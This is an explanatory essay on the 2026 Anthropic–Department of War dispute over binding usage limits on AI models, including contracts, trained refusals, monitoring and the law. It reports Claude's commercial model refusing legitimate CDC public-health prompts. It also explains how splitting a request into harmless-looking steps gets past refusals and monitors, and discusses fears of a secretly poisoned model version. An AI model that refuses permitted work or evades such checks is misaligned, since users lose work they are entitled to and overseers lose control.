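# Should AI developers be able to set binding limits on how their models are used?

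## The dispute that raised the question

Developers, the companies that train artificial intelligence models and decide on what terms others get them, commonly forbid some uses of their models. A developer may write the prohibition into a contract, train the model to decline certain requests, add software that detects abuse, or keep the model off the market. Each of these is a usage boundary. Many customers accept such limits as they accept other terms of service. Others, above all the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025), hold that buyers must be free to use what they buy for any lawful purpose. The disagreement became public in early 2026, when the Department and Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, could not agree on two prohibitions in a military contract.

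The product at issue was Claude, a frontier AI model, meaning one of the small group of most capable general-purpose AI systems. Like its main rivals, Claude is a large language model, a program that learns patterns in language from very large datasets and generates text in response to requests. With access to tools, it can also carry out tasks of many steps without a person directing each one. Individuals use Claude through a website. Businesses sign commercial contracts or connect their own software to the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Government agencies often get it from an intermediary, such as a cloud provider or a defense contractor that has built the model into its own product.

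Customers also agree to a usage policy, in which they promise not to use the model for listed purposes. Anthropic describes those on its list as applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready."

### Military use before the quarrel

The fullest public account of Anthropic's dealings with the government is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on August 27 in the lawsuit that followed. Much of its statement of undisputed facts rests on declarations from Anthropic's side that the government did not contest. US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. Some of their staff worked with it inside the Maven Smart System, which the contractor Palantir operates. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* describes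 Maven as the Pentagon's primary platform for organizing intelligence and other data.

In March 2025 the Department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, under a looser usage policy than the commercial product's. By January 2026 this policy allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. These two prohibitions became the red lines of the later dispute. Anthropic had to rely on the Department's promise to observe them, because it had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Department asked the model to do.

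The Department did not treat the red lines as a security problem at the time. One of its agencies gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into work across the Department. A month later Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for the civilian government, announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

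The government's legal briefs repeatedly mentioned a 2025 incident in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the agency and its suppliers to make the model usable for public health work.

### From negotiation to ultimatum

In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's own AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the Department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept the two red lines. For three months from December 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

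On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum that ordered an "any lawful use" provision into every Department contract for AI services. By late February three other suppliers, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, had agreed to let the Department use their tools in any "lawful" scenario, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

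In a January 15 email defending the red lines, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of "how these particular models behave," and that the company was not second-guessing the Department's expertise in running operations. That month he also published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. News stories citing unnamed insiders described both sides' positions, and both men complained about the coverage.

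Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were "understandable." He added that the Department had plenty of other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5:00 p.m. on February 27, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and would cut it off from the Department, the Department's partners and every other agency. He said the Department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

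### The refusal

Anthropic answered on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) set out the two exceptions and justified each separately.

He called the first "mass domestic surveillance." He wrote that Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, but that this kind of surveillance was "incompatible with democratic values," and that where it was legal, "this is only because the law has not yet caught up" with AI. As an example, he wrote that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that a powerful model could automatically combine them into a picture of any person's life, for huge numbers of people.

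Amodei's second exception covered "fully autonomous weapons," which he defined as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets." He objected mainly to the timing. He called partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy, and allowed that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he wrote that today's models were "simply not reliable enough" and that the oversight such weapons would need did not exist. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department on reliability and that the Department had not accepted.

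Amodei rejected the demand, writing that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request." He acknowledged the Department's "prerogative to select contractors most aligned with their vision" and promised to help it move to another supplier. He also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

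### The President's order and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump posted on Truth Social that Anthropic had tried to "STRONG-ARM the Department of War." He directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, with a six-month phaseout for agencies that already depended on it, such as the Department of War. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that Anthropic's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." He ordered the designation and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with Anthropic.

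Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal as Hegseth posted, according to a single anonymous source in Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). The source said the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of data on Americans, including location, browsing and financial records bought from data brokers. Amodei had singled out the same kind of data the day before. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Department's classified networks, according to KIOS's *OpenAI announces Pentagon deal after Trump bans Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that morning that he shared Anthropic's red lines.

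The formal papers were narrower than the posts. Michael completed a four-page risk memorandum on March 2, Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received the letter on March 4. The letter shut the company out of procurements that involve national security systems, but did not ban all commerce between Anthropic and military contractors. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the Department announced that the designation was "effective immediately," and its chief information officer gave the Department's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Amodei replied for Anthropic the same day in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). He said the company would go to court, apologized for the tone of a leaked internal post about the Department and OpenAI, and offered the military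 continued use of Claude at nominal cost during the changeover.

The changeover took longer than Hegseth had planned. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after his post, and the Department missed its late-August target for removing Claude. On October 5, an official told the BBC that the Department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products." MyJoyOnline reported that, according to people familiar with the matter, staff had still been using Claude the week before in research, intelligence work and operations against Iran. Lauren Kahn, a former US defense official now at Georgetown University, took the delay as evidence that such models "are not just plug and play."

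Anthropic's business grew elsewhere in government. On October 27 it announced a discounted offer to federal, state and local agencies, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. The courts had split over the government's measures, and in mid-November Anthropic was still seeking a rehearing of the ruling against it.

### Where the two sides differed

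The two sides' stated positions on the uses themselves were close. According to ClickOrlando's *Anthropic CEO says it 'cannot in good conscience accede' to Pentagon's demands* (2026), Sean Parnell, the Department's chief spokesman, wrote on February 26 that the military had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans," which he noted was illegal. He also wrote that it did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement." Michael said in a television interview that federal law and Department policy already barred both uses, and that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing." Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) offered support for "all lawful uses of AI for national security" apart from the two exceptions, which to the company's knowledge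 had not affected any government mission.

The remaining dispute was over whether the contract should forbid the two uses by name or leave the law as the only limit. If the law already ruled out both uses in every case, the extra clause would have made no practical difference to either side. Anthropic plainly thought there was a gap, since Amodei's data-broker example describes surveillance that is legal now. The Department said it objected to a supplier having any say at all. In its March 5 statement, quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk 'effective immediately'* (2026), it described the matter as "one fundamental principle" and refused to let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command." Amodei answered that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making."

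### Three questions inside the quarrel

Supporters and critics of Anthropic have often argued about different questions. One is whether a company that sells an AI model is entitled, legally and morally, to withhold it for a use that the law permits. Hegseth and Amodei were not far apart on this in their public statements. Hegseth pointed to his other vendors, and Amodei offered to leave. But the threat to use the Defense Production Act put the entitlement in doubt.

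A company can act within its rights and still choose badly, so whether a developer should refuse is a separate question. The answer may also differ between the two red lines. Someone could accept the limit on autonomous weapons as a manufacturer's warning about an unreliable product, but think Congress should decide how far domestic surveillance may go.

The dispute also raised the question of what a customer may do when a supplier sets limits. The mildest response is to decline to buy, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the Department's freedom to do that as undisputed. Shutting the supplier out of other companies' contracts is harsher, and compelling it to deliver is harsher still. People's views on these responses need not match their views on the red lines. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission,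 called the designation "massive overreach" because it would hurt the American AI sector and the military's access to the best technology. That objection applies whether or not Anthropic was wise to refuse. Someone could also admire the refusal and still think that a government at war may exclude a supplier it no longer trusts.

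## What makes a boundary binding

Anthropic's red lines were contractual promises that the company could not enforce by technical means. Contract terms, trained refusals, monitoring software and withholding the model differ in whom they bind, who can detect a breach and who can respond to it.

### Contract terms

Anthropic has never offered a model to any customer without a usage policy, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to set aside the supply chain risk designation.

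A promise binds only those who make it or who accept the product on its terms. In the military's case, the Department used Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. Those companies agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, and the Department worked under that policy with a special addendum for government.

A developer can learn of a breach by observing what the customer does or by hearing about it from someone else. It can then end the contract, decline to renew it or sue, but only after the forbidden use has begun. The parties may also disagree about what the contract forbids, such as whether profiling ten thousand people counts as "mass surveillance," and a judge may have to decide.

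Contracts have an advantage over software because they can refer to purpose. The same search through phone-location records might help find a kidnapped child or identify everyone at a protest. A contract can allow the first use and forbid the second, but a program that has access only to the records and the query may have no way to distinguish them.

The parties can also agree to exceptions, and then it matters who grants them. Michael stated in a declaration to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic denies that it ever asked for an approval role. The disagreement matters because the military can at least plan around a fixed prohibition. If officers had to call the supplier during an operation, the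 supplier would have an operational veto, meaning it could stop or delay a particular action.

### Trained refusals

A developer can also build a limit into the model itself. During training, it adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model tends to decline certain requests. This trained refusal affects everyone who uses that copy of the model, whether or not they signed anything. It takes effect at the moment of the request, without anyone at the developer having to notice the request.

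The model has little information beyond the text it receives, and usually cannot check who is asking or what they will do with the answer. A determined user can invent an innocent purpose, rephrase the request or split it into harmless-looking steps. Training is also imprecise. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed among its undisputed facts that models like Claude can produce responses that diverge from their trainers' goals, and that the risk is greater when they act with little or no human supervision. So a developer that thinks its model is too erratic for some task cannot count on it to refuse every time.

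Trained refusals can also block legitimate users. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff can have good reasons to ask questions that would look alarming from a stranger. The court found nothing in the record to suggest that the agency thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or negligently, or was unhappy with how the company fixed the problem.

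The government drew a more worrying lesson from the episode, and the D.C. Circuit appeals court partly agreed. The court counted Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency as evidence of risk, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Michael had raised a similar worry in an interview reported by Fortune (2026), imagining that "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" during the next conflict.

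The CDC case partly supports him. The users discovered the limit when they ran into it and needed the developer's help to get past it, which would be a serious problem in combat. The case is weaker evidence about Claude Gov, because Anthropic trains those models differently, for example to handle classified material that the commercial version may refuse.

Michael also objected to the model itself. He told CNBC that Claude would "pollute" the military's supply chain, and Quartz's *Claude would 'pollute' the Pentagon's supply chain, a top official says* (2026) summarized his complaint as being that policy preferences inside the model could leave troops with ineffective equipment. A customer can read a contract clause and bargain over it, but can find a trained disposition only by testing. The same is true of every large language model, however, and in the California case the government conceded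 that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

### Monitoring and blocking

Software separate from the model can read what users send and what the model produces, look for signs of prohibited use, and block a response or alert a human reviewer. Some of these programs are classifiers, which sort text into categories such as harmless and suspicious. Others are probes, which look for warning signs in the model's internal activity. The software constrains anyone whose requests pass through it. Whoever operates it controls detection and enforcement, and on a public service that is normally the developer or a cloud company.

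A developer can change this software without retraining the model. It can also use the software to spot a pattern across many requests that each look innocent, and then close the account. Anthropic said in its February 26 statement that it had shut down cyberattacks sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party that had tried to abuse Claude.

Monitoring can miss disguised requests, and it also produces false alarms. The larger difficulty is that it requires someone to look at the customer's data, which an intelligence agency will not let a supplier do. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a program that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot access the scores, and the program cannot block anything or alter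 the model's behavior.

### Withholding the model

The bluntest method is to keep the model off the market or give it only to chosen customers, since people without access cannot misuse it. The developer enforces the limit by controlling accounts and guarding the model's parameters. A breach happens through theft, a leak or a customer sharing access with outsiders.

Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop firms with links to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude. Withholding a model also blocks excluded customers' harmless uses, and it achieves little if a competitor will sell them something as good. The developer still needs one of the other methods for customers who do get the model.

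### One request in three settings

An analyst who has bought location, browsing and financial records on several million Americans might ask a model to combine them into a profile of each person who attended certain political rallies. This request is close to the example Amodei gave when he explained the red line on surveillance, and the red line would prohibit it even if the analyst bought the records legally.

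On a public service, the analyst accepts the usage policy when signing up. The model may decline the request if the analyst makes it all at once. If the analyst breaks the job into pieces, such as matching phone identifiers to home addresses and then sorting a list by date, each piece looks like ordinary data work and the model may well comply. Monitoring software is more likely to detect the whole pattern, and the contract gives the developer grounds to close the account. The developer can also refuse to let the analyst back in, though the analyst may get around that by using a new name or a rival's product. The analyst could finish some of the work before anyone reacted, but could not easily continue for months.

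An analyst inside the Department might use Claude Gov on a classified network. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic has no access to the model after handing it to the Department or one of its main contractors, so it cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To change the model's behavior, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.

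The cloud providers and the Department test a new model before it goes into operational use. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with answers from other models and from people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, and only responds to the Department's feedback and requests. Most of this account comes from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, but the government's lawyers relied on his description of the testing.

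So if the analyst makes the request there, the contract forbids it and nobody at Anthropic finds out. The monitoring program may give the prompt a high score, but the request still reaches the model. Claude Gov might decline it. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic restricted the two uses through both model safeguards and contract terms, whereas the court called the Department's usage policy "a purely contractual limit." Both descriptions can be right if some general training carries over to Claude Gov and nothing technical enforces the two clauses. The Department could also test for such refusals before accepting the model.

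Anthropic could still ask questions, and one of its executives asked a software vendor that supports the Department's operations about the use of Claude in a military operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic then tried to stop the use, and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to it. Michael's risk memorandum nevertheless listed the questioning as a reason to consider Anthropic hostile. Counting such questions against a supplier weakens its position if it can learn about breaches only by asking.

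The government's description of the danger changed as these facts came out. In a memorandum of March 2, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behavior during a military operation. On March 17 he declared it "reasonably likely" that the company would alter or shut off the Department's use of Claude, before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk in model updates. By summary judgment, government lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern," and that the threat was that Anthropic might secretly poison a new version.

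This narrower worry deserves to be taken seriously because training lets a developer shape each version. The D.C. Circuit relied on that point in September, writing that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Testing is the obvious protection, though it could miss a disposition that appears only in circumstances nobody thought to try. But the Department had not made that argument when it issued the designation. The California court noted that the administrative record, the file of documents behind the decision, did not discuss the tests or explain why they would be insufficient.

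In the last setting, the analyst downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and runs it on a private computer. The developer has no account to close. A license may prohibit the use, but the developer is unlikely to hear of it. If the model declines, the analyst can train it further until it complies. Monitoring software runs only if the analyst installs it. The developer can keep its next model private but cannot recall copies already downloaded.

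This appeals to a government that dislikes suppliers' conditions. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open-weight models are the best tool for state control over AI, because a government that holds the parameters does not depend on any vendor's policy. Grogan is right about control, but also claims that open models already match commercial ones on most tasks, and the Department's conduct suggests otherwise. Its officials had described Claude as "far and away the best" model, according to Anthropic, and they spent months negotiating for it when they could have downloaded an alternative for free.

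A military customer on a classified network has much of the same independence. But the Department remains under contract and will eventually want a newer model. Those two facts gave Anthropic its leverage over a use it could not see.

### What a model cannot do and what it should not do

A developer can set a boundary because the model is not good enough for the task and using it would cause accidents (a reliability limit), or because the use is wrong however well the model performs (a moral limit).

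A limit set because a model is unreliable should end once the model passes every test, and a customer with better evidence can argue for lifting it sooner. A moral limit would remain, and better performance might even strengthen the case for it. A customer who wants a moral limit removed has to change the developer's mind about right and wrong or find another supplier.

At first sight, each of Anthropic's red lines fits a different type. Amodei had called current models too unreliable for autonomous weapons and had not ruled the weapons out permanently, but he objected to surveillance because AI would be too good at it.

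In private emails that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed, Anthropic gave a technical reason for the surveillance limit as well, saying that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended." In the lawsuit, though, Anthropic said that giving up the usage limits it considered essential, including the one on weapons, would "contradict our deeply held values."

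A developer can consistently hold both kinds of reason at once. A surgeon might refuse to operate because the procedure is likely to fail and also because the patient has not consented. But the Department would answer the two kinds differently. It can answer a claim about reliability by saying that it tests models itself and knows more than a software company about weapons. That answer does not address a moral claim, to which the Department would naturally reply that elected officials should decide what the military may do. If a developer moves from one reason to the other, the customer can fairly suspect that no test result would ever have satisfied the developer.

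The reason for a limit also affects which tool makes sense. For a reliability limit, a developer could write a clause that expires when the model reaches an agreed score on an agreed test. Such a clause would be odd for a moral limit, where the developer has more reason to withhold the model or train it to refuse.

### Staged access to cyber-capable models

Governments do not seem to resent every limit a developer sets. The spread of the strongest hacking-capable models in 2026 went differently from the Department's fight with Anthropic. On April 7 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a plan to deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before giving anyone outside the company access. It later extended access to government partners and put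 substantial resources into securing critical software, at no charge to national security customers.

Less than six weeks earlier, the President had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, an order the same court had preliminarily blocked in late March. Agencies nevertheless wanted Mythos. According to news reports in the court record, the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for its use, and the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. On April 17, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. In September, OpenAI announced that it, too, would limit its strongest cyber tools, reserving the full cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model for a small group of testers.

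The reaction was milder partly because the limit mainly affected people outside the government. The government was among the selected customers, and security agencies share Anthropic's stated aim of helping defenders protect software. The Department could also point out that choosing buyers does not mean telling them how to fight. But choosing customers is still a policy decision that affects national security, and here a private company made the initial selection. Anyone who objects on principle to unelected executives making such decisions has grounds to object here too.

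The government did intervene to tighten control. On June 12 the Department of Commerce reportedly imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two of Anthropic's Claude models, and lifted them on June 30, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Export controls restrict who abroad may receive a product, so for those 18 days the developer did not have sole say over its customers.

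MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported that 17 former senior national security officials asked the D.C. Circuit on October 20 to reconsider its ruling on Anthropic. They cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos to show what the country could lose by shutting the company out. They also warned that developers would hesitate to adopt any safeguards if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation."

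Defenders who are left out of staged access have the most direct reason to complain about it. A hospital or small software firm faces the same attackers as a large bank but has to wait while the selected customers find and fix their own weaknesses. Its complaint grows stronger the longer the developer takes to widen access, because attackers may get comparable tools elsewhere in the meantime.

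## What "all lawful uses" covers

Hegseth's January 9 memorandum, which the Department of War (2026) issued as *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, is six pages long and mostly about speed. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and ordered that new models be put into service within 30 days of their public release. Near the end, he wrote that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to get the "any lawful use" clause into the contracts. He did not define "lawful" or say who would judge it.

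### What the clause changes

The Department and its suppliers must obey the law regardless of their contracts, so a promise to keep to lawful uses gives the Department almost no new duty. The clause mainly affects the developer, which gives up the right to forbid any lawful use. The developer may gain a little in return, because an unlawful use would breach a license that covers only lawful uses. If the developer learned of the breach, it could end the deal without waiting for a prosecutor or an injured citizen to act.

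The phrase also has a narrow and a broad reading. On the narrow reading, the developer permits every lawful use and cannot object to one under the contract. On the broad reading, the developer must also deliver a model that will carry out those uses, without trained refusals or filters that block them. President Trump moved toward the broad reading in June. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told security agencies to ensure that no company "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on. He also directed agency heads to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his policy, with waivers of up to a year.

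The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) read this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is less definite. Anthropic's red lines gave the company no technical means of preventing any use, but a right to cancel the contract might count as a capability to prevent use.

### Which law, and whose reading of it

American officials work under rules that vary widely in strength. The Constitution binds the Department, and so do statutes until Congress repeals them or a court strikes them down. A president can revoke an executive order, and the Department can rewrite its own directives. Memos rank below directives, and staff treat them as advice.

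The six tenets for responsible AI that the Pentagon sent out in 2021 belong to that lowest level. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials on ten of the Department's AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, which the tenets encourage. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explained that the tenets are "a memo, right, at the end of the day," so nobody had broken a rule.

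A use can thus be lawful and still contradict the Department's own policy. Hegseth made this more likely in January by creating a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements. The Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer may now also waive even the prohibitions in its AI directive, as long as law, regulation and government-wide policy allow the use, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. A developer that agrees to "all lawful uses" cannot count on a limit found only in agency policy, unless the contract names that policy and fixes its content.

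The Department's lawyers first decide what the law permits, and the Justice Department can settle legal questions for the whole executive branch. Courts get involved only if someone with a concrete injury sues, and people seldom learn that an intelligence agency has studied them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and rights groups who feared surveillance could not sue because they could not show that it was certain to reach them. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that NSPM-11 leaves accountability for AI with the military chain of command instead of external regulators.

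Officials can also interpret a law in secret. Starting in 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in private, accepted the government's argument that a power to demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation covered Americans' phone records in bulk. The public learned of this in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders. Two years later, a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorized the program. During those years, a supplier that had agreed to "all lawful uses" would have had no contractual ground to object, and probably would not have known the legal theory the government was relying on.

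The law can also change publicly. If a contract refers only to "applicable law," a new ban narrows what the customer may do and a repeal widens it, without renegotiation. The parties can instead write the current rules into the contract, so that a later repeal doesn't expand what the customer may do.

### Buying records about Americans

The Fourth Amendment is the first law that bears on Amodei's data-broker example. It forbids unreasonable searches, and the government normally needs a warrant to search someone's private papers. But in the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for information they hand to a business, such as bank records or the phone numbers they dial.

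The Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). It held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company, because the records reveal so much about that person's life. The majority called its decision narrow and said it did not consider collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security. The police in that case had compelled the phone company to hand over the records, so the justices did not decide whether an agency needs a warrant to buy location records from a data broker, a company that gathers them from phone apps and other sources and sells them.

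Government lawyers have relied on that difference. In early 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy commercially available data. The agency said that it stored Americans' location data separately and that its staff had received permission to search it five times in two and a half years. Its critics reply that the government learns the same things about a person whether it compels the records or buys them. The agency's defenders can answer that a purchase compels nobody, and that a hedge fund or a foreign government could buy the same data.

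The main statutes leave similar room for the government to buy personal data from brokers. The Stored Communications Act bars phone and internet providers from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it mostly does not cover brokers, because they do not provide phone or internet service. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act chiefly governs interception and compelled disclosure, and buying data usually involves neither. The Posse Comitatus Act limits the military's role in enforcing civilian law, but buying data for intelligence need not involve law enforcement.

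The Privacy Act of 1974 comes closer. It forbids agencies to keep records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights unless a statute or the person concerned authorizes it, or the records fall within an authorized law enforcement activity. That rule would apply to an analyst who profiled everyone at a political rally, but it might not apply to one who profiled everyone who had visited a particular neighborhood.

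The Department also has internal rules. Its 2016 manual for intelligence activities treats information that anyone can buy as publicly available. The Department's intelligence units may collect such information about Americans when they reasonably believe they need it for an authorized mission. Officials are supposed to consider extra safeguards when a collection is unusually large or sensitive. These rules do constrain collection, but the officials who want the data are also the ones who apply them.

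None of these rules depends on how easily someone can combine the records. When the law took shape, matching millions of phones to homes, employers and reading habits would have required a great many analysts, and the labor involved protected people whom no statute protected. A model could do most of that work. The reasoning in *Carpenter* might eventually extend to profiles assembled from purchased data, since the Court was worried about that kind of complete picture. Congress could also act. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop most such purchases without a court order, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. In the meantime, the Department's lawyers have a respectable argument that much of this is lawful, and a supplier bound by "all lawful uses" has agreed to allow it.

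NSPM-11 does little to change this. Trump barred agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance," which still allows surveillance that is authorized and lawful. The privacy advocacy group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's language on constitutional rights and privacy law as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

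The Department has its own reasons for not wanting a flat prohibition. To find a foreign spy's phone in an American city, an analyst may have to search records of many Americans' phones and discard nearly all of them. A clause that banned "mass surveillance" without defining it could leave the analyst unsure whether that search was allowed.

### A weapon that picks its own targets

The rule that officials cite most often on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. It also requires rigorous verification and realistic testing. According to DefenseScoop (2023), the Directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes one that a person can override but that "can select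 and engage targets without further operator input after activation." A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected.

The quoted requirement does not oblige a person to decide on each attack. A commander could exercise judgment earlier, by choosing the area, the type of target and the length of the mission, and then release a weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Directive does not make clear what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who determines it, and that it lets the United States keep developing and acquiring such weapons. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before its use in the field, but the deputy secretary can bypass either review if there is an urgent military need, according to SOFREP, a military news site.

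Michael's assurance that federal law and Department policy already barred lethal autonomous warfare is hard to reconcile with the Directive, which sets conditions on autonomous weapons but bans none of them outright. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Department official said that a human operator "has always been in the loop." That may well describe the Department's practice, but a supplier would be relying on practice rather than law, and the Directive is itself only Department policy. The law of war still applies, so the attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm. Human Rights Watch argues that nobody can ensure compliance with those rules without human judgment, but US law does not require that judgment to be made at the moment of each strike.

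The Directive may also be changing. In NSPM-11, signed on June 5, Trump gave the Department 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews afterwards. It is unclear whether the Department met the early September deadline, and the January 2023 text is the latest publicly known version. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous update as a Pentagon official under President Biden, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should write the human role into law. The Senate's draft of the annual defense bill uses the Directive's phrase about appropriate human judgment and, like the Directive, does not define it.

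The more immediate gap concerns software like Claude, because the Directive excludes systems that are not weapons. A language model that ranks possible targets for an officer to approve would ordinarily fall outside it. NOTUS cited reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That is about one every 86 seconds, but many people were working at once, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on each target. Under the Directive, an operator who approves a model's suggestion after a glance has still "selected" the target, so any missile then fired counts as semi-autonomous. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, recommends treating the targeting software as a weapon system itself. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, attributes the problem to a lack of agreement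 on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes the main clauses of the contract the company reached on February 27 and of an amendment announced on March 2. Less is known about Google's agreement of late April. The Information reported its terms, and eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quotes several of them. Reuters said in a story published in The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify the report, though a Google spokesperson described the agreement as an amendment to an existing contract. xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), but no text of its contract is publicly known.

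| Agreement | Wording or measure | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February | The Department may use the system "for all lawful purposes" | None beyond the law |
| OpenAI, February | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Restates existing rules |
| OpenAI, February | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | Largely restates existing rules |
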